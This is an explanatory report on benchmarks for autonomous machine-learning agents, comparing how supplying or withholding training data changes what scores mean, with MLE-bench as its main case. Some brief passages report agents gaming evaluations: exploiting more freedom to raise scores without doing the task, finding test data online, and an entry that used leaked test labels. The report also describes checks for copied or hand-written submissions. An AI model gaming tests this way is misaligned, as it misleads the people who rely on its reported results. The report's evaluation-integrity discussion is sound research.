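# Benchmarks for Autonomous Machine-Learning Agents: What Changes When the Agent Must Find Its Own Data

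## Background: ML agents, their benchmarks and the data they are given

A machine-learning agent, or ML agent, is a language model that writes and runs code over many steps to build or train another machine-learning model. A person gives it a goal, such as a program that recognises a certain plant in photographs. The agent then works alone, often for hours, reading files, writing a training program, running it, checking the result and trying again. Researchers compare such agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Some benchmarks provide the training data at the start, while others require the agent to find, choose or write it.

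The scores matter outside the field because people read them as measures of how much AI research AI can carry out. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) proposed *MLE-bench* as a gauge for the safety policies of OpenAI (Preparedness Framework), Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy) and Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework). They were concerned that agents able to improve their own training code could advance the strongest models much faster than human researchers do, and faster than anyone could make those models safe. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) also designed *PostTrainBench* to track the automation of AI research.

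Research of that kind includes a lot of work on data. Chan and colleagues point out that their tasks come with clean, well-documented datasets, whereas in real AI research working out the dataset is often part of the problem. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025), a survey of evaluation tools, adopts an existing list of sixteen data science activities. The list has separate entries for discovering data sources, acquiring data, simulating data and modelling.

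### Agents and scaffolds

An ML agent consists of a language model, which only produces text, and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a work loop. In the arrangement that Rank and colleagues describe, the scaffold gives the model the record of the work so far, runs any command in the model's reply, adds the output to the record and repeats. The commands typically let the model read and write files, run programs and search the web. The scaffold also condenses the record when it grows too long for the model to process at once.

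Some scaffolds add a search strategy. AIDE, a scaffold for data-science competitions, keeps a tree of candidate programs. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) extends AIDE so that each step either repairs a failed program or starts new variants from the best program so far. A score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and Chan and colleagues ask anyone reporting a result on their benchmark to name both.

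An agent decides the steps of a task itself. With an assistant, as Testini and colleagues use the word, a person decides the order of the steps and the language model helps with each.

### One task, from instructions to grade

MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given problem. In one of the easier competitions, entrants build a model that can tell whether an aerial photograph contains a columnar cactus, *Neobuxbaumia tetetzo*. The photographs are 32-by-32-pixel thumbnails. According to the competition text in *Aerial Cactus Identification Kaggle* (2020), a separate table labels each training picture, with a 1 where there is a cactus.

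The agent has up to 24 hours in an isolated workspace on a machine with one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in training. Its instructions give the locations of the competition's description and the folder of pictures. It must train a model, run it on a set of unlabelled test pictures and save the predictions as a table in a specified place. The agent may not fill in the predictions by looking at the pictures itself or look up other people's solutions. A checking tool reports whether the table has the right format but doesn't give a score.

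In a plausible run, the agent lists the files, opens a few pictures and counts how many contain a cactus. It writes a program that trains a small neural network on most of the labelled pictures and measures the network's accuracy on the rest. The first attempt crashes because of a wrong file path, which the agent fixes. Over the following hours it tries a larger network, adds mirrored copies of the pictures, trains for longer, and keeps whichever changes raise the accuracy. Finally, it runs the best network on the test pictures and saves the predicted probability that each one contains a cactus.

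The grading program compares those probabilities with labels that the agent never had. It scores them by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random picture with a cactus above a random picture without one (ties count as half). Guessing therefore scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. MLE-bench then compares the score with the leaderboard of the original human competitors and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal if it ranks high enough. In a competition with a thousand or more teams, a bronze medal requires a place in the top 10%.

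### Training, validation and test data

Training data are the examples from which a model learns. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until the outputs fit the examples. Validation data are labelled examples that the developer keeps out of training and uses to compare versions of the model, like the pictures on which the agent above measured its networks. Test data are used for the final grade.

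Kaggle's cactus competition had 17,500 training pictures and 4,000 test pictures. Kaggle often keeps its test labels private even after a competition ends, so Chan and colleagues divided the labelled training pictures into new training and test sets, in the same proportion as the original split. That leaves roughly 14,200 pictures for the agent to train on and 3,300 for grading.

These divisions produce two kinds of score. An in-loop score is visible to the agent while it works, and the agent can use it to choose its next step. A held-out score comes from data that played no part in the agent's decisions. In the cactus run, the accuracy on the pictures that the agent set aside is an in-loop score, and the final grade is a held-out score. Test-set results are also in-loop scores if the benchmark reports them to the agent during the run and the agent uses them to choose its next step.

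Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. A model that has trained on the answers to a mathematics exam can score well on that exam without being any better at mathematics. An ML agent may put test questions into the training set of the model it is building, or the language model inside the agent may already have been trained on the test data. Chan and colleagues found an example of the second case in early experiments, when a version of GPT-4 was given the first few rows of data from a well-known Kaggle competition about the Titanic and reproduced several more from memory. They also use "contamination" more broadly than this report does, to include a model's familiarity with published winning solutions.

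### Base models and post-training

In many newer benchmarks, the agent must train a language model, usually a small one, instead of an image classifier. Developers build a language model in stages. The first, pretraining on a very large body of text, produces a base model, which can continue a passage but has not yet learned to follow instructions. If asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with more quiz questions. Post-training is further training that turns a base model into a useful assistant or a specialist in a task such as writing code.

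The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on inputs paired with the desired outputs. Rank and colleagues describe an agent that was preparing a small model to give health advice. The agent made up patients' messages, one of which began "I've been having headaches", wrote a suitable reply to each and fine-tuned the model on the pairs.

A training recipe is the full set of choices that turns a dataset into a trained model. It includes the model's design, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model's parameters), the schedule that sets the size of those adjustments at each stage, and the number of passes through the data. Changing either the recipe or the data produces a different model.

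### The four data conditions

A benchmark's data condition is its rule on what training data the agent receives and what it may add. Most benchmarks for ML agents fall under one of four conditions. They appear here in order of increasing freedom for the agent, with the cactus task as a running example.

Under locked data, the agent receives training data that it may not change or add to. In a cactus task of this kind, the agent could redesign the network but could not remove a blurred photograph. In the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, Zhao and colleagues ask the agent to make a small language model train faster and tell it not to change the settings that name the training and validation files.

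In the supplied dataset condition, the task comes with a training set that the agent may clean and transform. For example, the agent can discard blurred photographs, correct labels that look wrong or add mirrored copies of images. MLE-bench (Chan et al.) fits this condition because it puts each competition's data in the agent's workspace and leaves out competitions that required data from other websites.

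In the candidate pool condition, the agent chooses a training set from a large fixed collection. The cactus version might offer a million aerial photographs of deserts, farms and car parks, and allow the agent to train on ten thousand of them. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced Curation-Bench, a benchmark whose main task is to select 10,000 examples from about 665,000 that pair images with text. The benchmark's instructions also mention mixing, filtering and rewriting, but the agent still works from the pool.

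Open sourcing gives the agent no training data. It would receive the name of the cactus and a description of the test, and would have to find photographs of that species, then check whether anyone has labelled them and whether they resemble the test pictures. PostTrainBench, from Rank and colleagues, works this way. It gives the agent a base model, a target test and ten hours on one GPU, and the agent must obtain the training data itself.

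An agent can meet the open sourcing condition by generating synthetic data, which are examples produced by a program or a model rather than collected from the world, such as the invented patients' messages above. It may also download a published dataset, or combine downloaded and generated examples.

### Settings that often change with the data condition

Benchmarks that differ in their data condition usually differ in other ways too, and three of these are easy to confuse with it.

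Whether an agent has internet access is a separate question from whether it must find its own data. An agent that must find its own data will usually need the web, but it could also write every example itself on a machine with no connection. An agent with a fixed training set could use the web to read research papers without changing that set. Zhao and colleagues keep the data fixed and supply some of that research knowledge directly, as optional hints that range from pseudocode to a short mock paper. MLE-bench has no single rule on internet access. Chan and colleagues ask developers to state whether their agent had it, so two scores on the same tasks can come from agents with different access.

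Permission to use pretrained models is a separate matter. It can partly substitute for data, because a network that has already learned from millions of ordinary photographs needs far fewer cactus pictures than one trained from scratch. Pretrained models can also label, filter or generate training examples. A benchmark may allow them as a starting point for training but forbid their use in preparing data, or the reverse. In PostTrainBench, the agent may fine-tune only the base model it is given and may not submit a ready-made assistant instead, but Rank and colleagues let it download and run other models. They forbid it to generate data through the paid OpenAI service that some of the tests use for grading.

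Tasks with fixed training data can still differ in how much of the training recipe the agent may change. The speedrun tasks of Zhao and colleagues derive from a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as fast as possible. The agent may rewrite most of the training program but may not change the data. The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on another track of the same contest, in which the data and model architecture are fixed and the agent may change only the optimiser and related settings.

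Benchmarks that give the agent some control over the data also differ in whether it can choose the training recipe. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests how well language models repair, organise and construct training data, notes that the agent chooses both the data and the training method in PostTrainBench, while the recipe is fixed in Curation-Bench. *AutoDataBench* also fixes the recipe within each task. The table shows the two dimensions side by side.

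| Benchmark | Data condition | What the agent may change in the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser track run by Prime Intellect | Locked data | The optimiser and related settings |
| Speedrunning benchmark of Zhao and colleagues | Locked data | Most of the training program |
| MLE-bench, from Chan and colleagues | Supplied dataset | The whole recipe |
| Curation-Bench, from Kang and colleagues | Candidate pool | Nothing |
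| PostTrainBench, from Rank and colleagues | Open sourcing | Everything except the base model |

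## What a score can mean under each data condition: an analysis of the task definitions

Control over the data and control over the recipe both fit into one short formula. Kang and colleagues define their tasks with a version of it:

S = E(T(M, D))

In the formula, M is the starting model, D the training data, T the training recipe and E the evaluation. The recipe turns the starting model and the data into a trained model, and the evaluation gives the trained model a score, S. In the cactus task, M is an untrained neural network, D is the set of labelled pictures, T is the training program, and E is the grading on the test pictures.

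The formula has no term for the agent itself, so the agent affects the score only through the terms that the benchmark lets it set, which the table marks with a prime (′). The score can therefore only be evidence of how well the agent sets those terms.

| Data condition | Formula | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Locked data | S = E(T′(M, D)) | The recipe, within the benchmark's limits |
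| Supplied dataset | S = E(T′(M, f′(D))) | The recipe, and f, the cleaning and transformation of the given data |
| Candidate pool | S = E(T(M, D′)) | Which examples to take from the pool, up to a size limit |
| Open sourcing | S = E(T′(M, D′)) | The recipe, and data from any permitted source |

The last two rows follow Curation-Bench and PostTrainBench, but either data condition could be paired with a free or fixed recipe. *DataMaster* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that searches the web for training data while the learning algorithm stays fixed. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives agents example tasks and public code repositories but no ready-made training set. The agents submit the data they produce with a few permitted training settings, and a shared service does the training. Because submissions include those settings, Meng and colleagues avoid calling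 the benchmark a comparison of data alone.

*VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse. It supplies the training data and blocks the internet, but lets the agent rewrite both the data and the training code. In two of the five tasks, the agent may also change the scaffold that the finished model uses on the test problems, which adds another term to the formula.

All this makes it hard to learn about the data condition by comparing scores across benchmarks. Curation-Bench and PostTrainBench, for example, also differ in their starting models and tests. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) allows a closer comparison, between the original and rebuilt versions of two sets of data-analysis questions. Each question originally came with its own files. The rebuilt version puts all the files of a set into one collection,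 so an agent has to find the right files before it can answer. The grading methods are the same, but some questions were dropped because they did not suit the new format, such as those that need no file. A fair comparison would therefore have to use only the questions that remain.

### The skills that each condition adds or removes

Open sourcing calls for the most skills, because the agent does the work that other people have already done when a dataset is supplied. It first has to use the test named in the instructions to infer which examples would help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Open Dataset Search in the LLM Era* that such needs are hard to express as keywords. A dataset's title and description may also not show whether it is relevant, since that can depend on its contents and the task. For example, a collection called "cactus images" might hold close-ups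 of potted plants.

The agent must then search for useful sources, which are scattered across repositories and the open web. Du and colleagues describe their quality as uneven and their licences as often unclear. Data from different sources are also rarely compatible. One collection might list the species in each picture and another might have a box around each plant, while the cactus test requires a single probability. The agent has to map the labels onto each other, convert the files and remove duplicates before it can train.

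The agent must also keep test questions out of its training data. In Curation-Bench, an automatic check looks for exact matches and long shared passages, and returns a failed dataset to the agent before any training starts. In PostTrainBench, the agent has to screen the data itself. In a run that Rank and colleagues reproduce, Claude Opus 4.5 was preparing a small model for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, and wrote a filter that removed any training example defining one of more than 70 functions it associated with the test.

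It is hard to know when to stop looking for data because, as Du and colleagues note, the value of a source often becomes clear only after training on it. People face the same problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Resource Rational Dataset Search Interfaces* that workers check a dataset more closely when the uncertainty matters, and go ahead once its remaining flaws are acceptable for the task.

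Finally, searching for data and training share the same time budget. In the HumanEval run, the agent assembled 203,178 training examples and began training for two passes over them. The command timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, with training 38% complete. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, then made a last attempt with 30,000. The model went from 0% to 37.3% on the agent's own check of 150 problems. The agent could not use most of the data it had gathered because its training recipe was too slow to get through it in time.

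| Skill | Locked data | Supplied dataset | Candidate pool | Open sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating what data the task needs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Searching | No | No | Within the pool | Yes |
| Judging quality | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judging licences | No | No | No | Yes |
| Converting formats | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes |
| Removing test overlap | No | Rarely | Partly, with an automatic check | Yes |
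| Deciding when to stop looking | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Splitting time between data and training | No | Between cleaning and training | Little, if the recipe is fixed | Yes |
| Designing the recipe | Yes | Yes | Not in Curation-Bench | Yes, in PostTrainBench |

Open sourcing, where the agent finds its own data, can also leave a skill untested. An agent given a dataset has to work with it, even if the dataset is small, badly labelled or in an unusual format. Under open sourcing, the agent can often download something cleaner instead. A hospital that wants a model trained on its own records would care whether an agent can work with the data it is given, and a high open-sourcing score would not show that.

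### How two agents can change places

Because the conditions require different skills, they can rank the same agents differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agent A is good at training and gets 0.90 of the performance possible with whatever data it has, but is poor at finding data and finds a set worth only 0.50 of an ideal one. Agent B gets 0.75 of the possible performance and finds data worth 0.80 of an ideal set.

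If the benchmark supplies an ideal training set, only the first skill counts and A leads B by 0.90 to 0.75. If the agents must find their own data, the result depends on how the two skills combine. One rule multiplies them, which gives A 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 and B 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. A weakest-link rule takes the lower of the two numbers as the score.

| Arrangement | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
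| Ideal data supplied | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Open sourcing, skills multiply | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Open sourcing, weakest link | 0.50 | 0.75 |

B wins under both rules, but the rules rest on different assumptions. Multiplying assumes that an agent gets the same share of the potential out of any data, so A's 0.90 would have to hold for messy web data as well as clean data. That could easily be false, because an agent that trains models well may also be good at limiting the damage from wrong labels. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that in real systems, the effect of a change to the data or the training code depends on how the parts work together.

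The weakest-link rule assumes that one skill is a bottleneck, so improving the other does nothing. This is plausible when the data lack something essential. If the training data contain no cacti, no training recipe will enable an untrained network to recognise one. The rule is less plausible when the data are merely noisy, since a better recipe would usually still help.

The choice of rule can decide the winner. Suppose A improves until the data it finds are worth 0.70. Multiplying now puts A ahead, 0.63 to 0.60, while the weakest-link rule still puts B ahead, 0.75 to 0.70. So even perfect measurements of both skills would not always be enough to predict the open-sourcing ranking.

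When the skills multiply, the ranking reverses only if B's advantage in finding data (0.80 ÷ 0.50, or 1.6 times) is larger than A's advantage in training (0.90 ÷ 0.75, or 1.2 times). If A were better at both, it would lead under either condition. That could well be usual when one agent runs on a much stronger language model than the other. Reversals are more likely between agents of similar overall strength, which are also the agents people most need a benchmark to tell apart.

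Neither rule accounts for time. A scored 0.90 in a run where it did not have to look for data. Given the same number of hours under open sourcing, A would spend some of them searching, and it might score below 0.90 with whatever data it found.

### When open sourcing becomes supply from memory

The difference between the conditions can also disappear. Suppose the target is a famous test, and every agent recalls the same popular public dataset for it from pretraining. Each agent downloads that dataset within minutes and spends the rest of the run on the recipe. D is then the same for every agent, so the task is in effect one with a supplied dataset.

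If the shared dataset is worth 0.80 of the ideal, multiplying gives A 0.72 and B 0.60, which restores the original order. Under the weakest-link rule A also leads, 0.80 to 0.75. But if the shared dataset is worth only 0.70, the weakest-link rule gives both agents 0.70, and the score no longer shows that A is better at training.

PostTrainBench seems to come fairly close to this case. Rank and colleagues report that the agents mostly took their training data from existing public datasets, and they name MBPP (a set of short Python exercises), glaive-function-calling and Hermes. In the HumanEval run, the agent searched the web for a dataset by name, Magicoder OSS-Instruct, so it was fetching something it already knew about, which takes much less skill than discovering an unknown source. The agents still had to decide how much data to use, what to filter out and how to mix sources, so their final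 training sets probably differed.

A benchmark can make it less useful for an agent to recall a known dataset. *DatasetResearch* (Li, Jiang et al., 2025) tests how well agents find or generate a dataset that fits a written request. It bases part of the benchmark on datasets whose owners must approve each download, so an agent that identifies the original cannot simply fetch it. Choosing a target with no well-known training set should have a similar effect.

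### Construct validity

Whether a reversal is a problem depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Psychologists faced this question long ago with tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They call such a quality a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct people say it does. The question of construct validity arises whenever people treat a test as a measure of something that can't be measured directly, according to a classic 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl that *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes. An agent's ability to do machine-learning research is a construct, whereas a cactus classifier's accuracy on a set of test pictures can be measured directly.

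*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to AI. One of its examples is GLUE, a set of English tests used to measure general language understanding. GLUE mixes knowledge of the language with knowledge of the world, so a low score does not show which of the two a model lacks. A low score under open sourcing has the same problem, since it may come from poor data or a poor recipe.

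Raji and colleagues also trace the supplied training set to the 1980s, when researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework. Competitors each derive a prediction rule from the same public training dataset, and a referee scores the rules. Giving everyone the same data made sense because the purpose was to compare algorithms. Raji and colleagues object to reading such results as evidence of a general ability, and they argue for keeping benchmarks to concrete, well-defined tasks. By that standard, a claim that an agent "trains good models on clean, labelled datasets" fits MLE-bench well, but a claim that it "can do AI research" goes far beyond what the benchmark tests.

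Claims often lack such support. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered any evidence of construct validity. In 61.2%, the quality being tested combined several abilities, which Bean and colleagues recommend measuring separately. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticism from several fields, reports the more basic problem that many benchmarks do not clearly define what they are meant to measure.

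*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists two main ways a test can miss its construct. Construct underrepresentation means the test covers only part of the quality it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means something outside that quality affects the score. Supplying the data risks underrepresentation, because the test leaves out finding the data. Requiring the agent to find its own data risks irrelevant variance, because a broken download link or a lucky search can change the score.

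Whether a benchmark should supply the data depends on the claim its score is meant to support. If the claim is that an agent designs good training recipes, differences in the data it finds are noise, and a supplied dataset removes them. Those differences are part of what the test should measure if the claim is that the agent can carry out post-training without help.

Scores can provide some evidence of what a benchmark measures. Tests of the same quality should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of different qualities. If supplied-data and open-sourcing benchmarks both measure skill at machine learning, they should rank agents in much the same order. If the rankings differ substantially, at least one of the benchmarks measures something else, but the comparison wouldn't show which. Similar rankings would be reassuring but not conclusive because,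 as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) notes, few if any existing benchmarks have been validated. For a proper comparison, researchers would need to run the same agents under both data conditions with everything else equal.

### Isolation and coverage

The main argument for supplying the data is that it shows what caused a difference in scores. When two agents start from the same dataset, the better result must come from the recipe, the cleaning or chance. Peng and colleagues say this is why most earlier benchmarks for self-improving AI let the agent change only one component. The same logic supports fixing the recipe and varying only the data, as *DataComp* (2023) does. Meng and colleagues criticise broader benchmarks because they "entangle" an agent's research decisions with the optimisation, the evaluation and the surrounding software.

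Supplied data also keep scores comparable over time. The web changes, so an agent tested next year may find a dataset that did not exist when its predecessor ran, and score higher without being more skilled. Supplied data also leave agents fewer ways to cheat. Peng and colleagues warn that the more an agent is allowed to change, the more chances it has to raise its score without doing the task, and they block internet access partly to keep agents from finding the test data.

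The case for open sourcing, where the agent finds its own data, is that collecting data is a large part of the job and most benchmarks omit it. Testini and colleagues compared 19 evaluations of data-science agents against their list of activities. None covered acquiring data. Only one required the agent to explore possible data sources, and it did not score that step. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns more generally against testing only the part of an ability that is easiest to score, and a prediction task with a clean dataset and hidden labels is very easy to score.

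PostTrainBench covers much more of the job. Benchmarks that supply the data could mislead someone who wants to know how much of AI research could be automated. Their scores make automation look closer than it is if agents are worse at finding data than at using it, and further away if agents are better at finding it.

With this wider coverage, a single score mixes several skills with luck. On PostTrainBench's function-calling test, which checks whether a model can write correct commands for other software, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 50.8 points. The standard deviation of its average score across all seven tests was 2.5 points. PostTrainBench doesn't separate the causes, so we can't tell how much of the spread came from the choice of data and how much from failed training runs. Luck also affects scores when the benchmark supplies the data.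 In MLE-bench, OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt at each, and in 34.1% when the best of eight attempts counted.

I would be a mistake to treat either arrangement as the correct one for every purpose.

A company choosing an agent to work on its own records needs a supplied-data score, while a safety team estimating how far agents can automate post-training needs an open-sourcing score. Bean and colleagues accept composite tests where no single measure is adequate, if each component also gets its own score. An open-sourcing benchmark would do this by publishing each agent's training set and retraining the same starting model on it with a standard recipe. If all the sets gave similar results, the agents' recipes would account for most of the differences in the original scores.

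## Benchmarks that supply the dataset

MLE-bench, the set of 75 Kaggle competitions that includes the cactus task, has public scores going back to October 2024. Since then, the best agents have gone from winning a medal in about one in six competitions to about three in four. Part of this rise depends on how the benchmark supplies its data.

### Choosing the competitions

Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions. They left out the Community Competitions, whose quality Kaggle vets less strictly, and went through the remaining 586 by hand. At least two machine-learning engineers screened each competition in the final set.

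The 75 competitions cover 15 kinds of problem. Excluding training time, an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution in under two hours for the 22 labeled low complexity, in two to ten hours for the 38 labeled medium, and in more than ten hours for the 15 labeled high. Running all 75 once takes 1,800 GPU-hours, so some developers use only the 22 low-complexity ones, known as MLE-bench Lite.

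Several of the screening rules concern the data. The training and test data had to come from the same distribution, meaning that both contain the same kinds of examples in similar proportions. The competition's description had to be complete, and the licence had to allow the benchmark to use the data. Under open sourcing, an agent would have to settle such questions itself, including whether the data fit the test and whether it may use them. Chan and colleagues also avoided datasets widely used outside Kaggle, such as the MNIST handwritten digits, which a language model is more likely to have encountered in pretraining.

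The same-distribution rule allowed Chan and colleagues to replace the test sets that Kaggle had kept private. They usually moved 10% of the labelled examples into a new test set, but some competitions needed a different split. In one about lung disease, they split the data by patient so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. For a competition from the clothing retailer H&M, they used the last seven days of purchases as the new test set. A contest to detect ink in ancient scrolls had only three labelled samples, so moving one left the agent with two. They confirmed that each competition's example submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets.

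The rule also helps the agent, which can hold out a sensibly chosen tenth of its own training examples and use its score on them as a fair estimate of its final grade.

### Medals and percentiles

The threshold for a medal depends on the number of teams. The top-10% rule for bronze applies only to the largest competitions. With 250 to 999 teams, bronze goes to the top 100, and with fewer teams it goes to the top 40%. In the larger competitions, gold goes to the top ten places, plus one for every 500 teams. MLE-bench applies these thresholds even to competitions that gave no medals on Kaggle. Its main score is the percentage of attempts that win a medal of any colour.

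The comparison with people is approximate. The human teams often had weeks or months and could usually train on the examples that are now in the test set, but the agents have newer tools.

The thresholds can also treat nearly identical results very differently. On the cactus leaderboard, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1. *MLE-World* (2026), a paper on predicting the outcomes of machine-learning experiments, reports that a submission scoring 0.99996 lands at the 87.7th percentile and wins nothing.

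For this reason Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, prefer the percentile rank, 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1), where N is the number of entries and R is the agent's place. The choice of measure can change the winner. On a subset of 30 MLE-bench competitions, CobraAgent won medals more often than the strongest version of AIRA2 (78.9% against 72.2%), but its average percentile was lower (72.7 against 81.5). In the competitions where CobraAgent missed a medal, it presumably placed much lower than AIRA2.

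### Internet access and outside data

MLE-bench doesn't ban internet access and has no general rule on outside data. However, the agent receives the competition's original description, and some descriptions include their own rules. For example, the description for a contest on predicting the magnetic interaction between two atoms required entrants to disclose any outside data or pretrained models on a forum by a set date.

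MLE-bench therefore supplies a dataset but does not always prevent the agent from using other data. An agent with internet access could add data of its own, and this could be detected only by checking the record of the run.

### Scores since 2024

In the first results, from October 2024, o1-preview with the AIDE scaffold did best, winning medals in 16.9% of competitions. It produced a valid submission in only 82.8% of attempts. Many of the agents' failures came from basic mistakes, such as running commands that overloaded the machine's memory or not using the tool that checks a submission's format. With GPT-4o, AIDE won medals in 8.7% of competitions, while two general-purpose scaffolds won them in 4.4% and 0.8%. Those two often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, although they had 24 hours.

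The newest results are in *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). Its agent matched the best earlier score under the usual 24-hour limit and reached 76.0% with 48 hours. The table gives some of the intermediate results.

| Date | Agent | Language model | Hours | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 16.9% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 31.6% |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 43.6% |
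| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 | 61.3% |
| 2026 | AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 70.7% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 | 70.7% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 48 | 76.0% |

The trend is clear, but small gaps between entries mean little. Pro² Agent ran once under each time limit, and its two scores differ by four medals. Its GPU was also more powerful than the one Chan and colleagues recommend. *Praxist* (2026), which presents another agent, leaves the public leaderboard out of its comparisons because entries there follow different conventions.

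Disarray's 24-hour score of 77.8%, from February 2026, is higher than any in the table, but its entry is marked for using leaked test labels. Chan and colleagues list several competitions in which the supplied files reveal the answers. For instance, in one about requests for free pizza, a field with the giver's username shows whether the request succeeded. They have postponed the repairs until a second version of the benchmark to keep existing scores valid.

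### Where the gains came from

Better language models account for part of the rise. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the same scaffold with two versions of Google's Gemini, and its average percentile after 24 hours rose from 71.8 with Gemini 3.0 to 81.5 with Gemini 3.1. *MARS* (2026) reports that the AIRA-dojo scaffold's medal rate on the high-complexity competitions rose from 20.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31.1% with Gemini 3 Pro.

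Most of the newer scaffolds also write many candidate programs and build on the best ones. *MLEvolve* (2026) describes a typical set-up, with up to 500 search steps per competition and three branches running in parallel. Whenever one of AIRA2's eight GPUs is free, the system picks a high-scoring program from the population it keeps, and an agent changes that program or combines it with another.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran eight GPUs on attempts that each started from scratch, to test whether the search mattered or only the hardware. After 72 hours these reached an average percentile of 65.2, only slightly above the 63.5 of the full search on a single GPU. The full search on eight GPUs reached 76.0, so most of the benefit of the extra GPUs came from letting each attempt build on earlier ones.

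A search of this kind needs a score for every candidate, and the quality of that score matters a great deal. Before a run, AIRA2 (Hambardzumyan et al.) sets aside 20% of the labelled data and hides the labels from the agents. Half of this data provides the score that guides the search, and the other half is used to decide which program to submit. The paper compares this with the more common arrangement, in which agents make their own validation splits and report their own scores.

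| Scoring of candidates | Average percentile after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden validation data | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents' own splits and scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |

When the agents used their own scores, two more days of search brought no improvement. Earlier researchers had attributed such plateaus to overfitting, in which a program fits the validation examples too closely. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute them to noise instead. A lucky data split or a bug in the scoring code, they say, makes a weak program look strong, and the search builds on it. As evidence, they report that test results kept improving under the fixed score, even when they used the same data to guide the search and choose the final program.

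The gains from longer runs depend on the score in the same way. GPT-4o with AIDE raised its medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8% when Chan and colleagues allowed 100 hours, but its medal count sometimes fell during a run because AIDE picked the wrong program as its best. Newer agents use the time better. In *ScienceFlow* (2026), an agent had medals in 35 of the 75 competitions after four hours and in 54 by the end, counting the best of three runs.

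Ensembling, or combining the predictions of several trained models, also needs a score, because the agent must choose which models to combine and how to weight them. Pro² Agent searches over such weights in its last stage and keeps the settings with the best validation result.

Looking up known methods, by contrast, can help before there is any score. Chen and colleagues tested this on MLE-bench Lite. An agent that started coding straight away won medals with 12.1% of its first complete solutions, and one that searched for relevant methods first won them with 28.8%. Pro² Agent, which works out what is likely to limit performance and then looks for remedies, reached 57.6%. After five scored candidates, the three rates were 30.3%, 36.4% and 66.7%. The simple search agent's lead over the agent that started coding straight away shrank from about 17 points to 6, so trial and error made up for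 some of the missing knowledge.

Agents can also bring knowledge from their own earlier work. In *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), an agent won medals in 40.9% of the Lite competitions when it started without saved skills, and in 77.3% when it could use skills saved over a series of earlier passes. The second figure isn't comparable with the score of an agent that has had no practice.

Search, long runs and ensembling rely on labelled examples that resemble the test. MLE-bench guarantees such examples through its same-distribution rule. An agent that has to find its own data can use these techniques only if it also has a reliable way to score what it builds.

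### Memorised competitions and copied solutions

Because the competitions are public, a language model may have read the winning solutions during pretraining. Chan and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-4o. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have seen in training, so they measured the model's familiarity with each competition by the average probability its base version gave to each token on the competition's main page and in its five most popular discussion posts. They found no correlation between familiarity and the agent's score.

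MLE-bench also tested GPT-4o on rewritten versions of all 75 descriptions, with Kaggle's name, the competition's title and other clues removed. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of the disguised competitions and 8.5% of the originals. This is good evidence that recognizing a competition doesn't have a large effect, but the figures are uncertain enough that the real drop could be about two points, or roughly a quarter of the score.

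Dolos, a program that detects shared passages of code even when the variable names differ, was used to check for copying. It compared each medal-winning submission with the 50 top public notebooks for that competition. No submission reached the 60% similarity that would have triggered a review. A second tool, which searched the logs for other kinds of rule-breaking, flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as written by hand, but inspection showed that all of these were false alarms.

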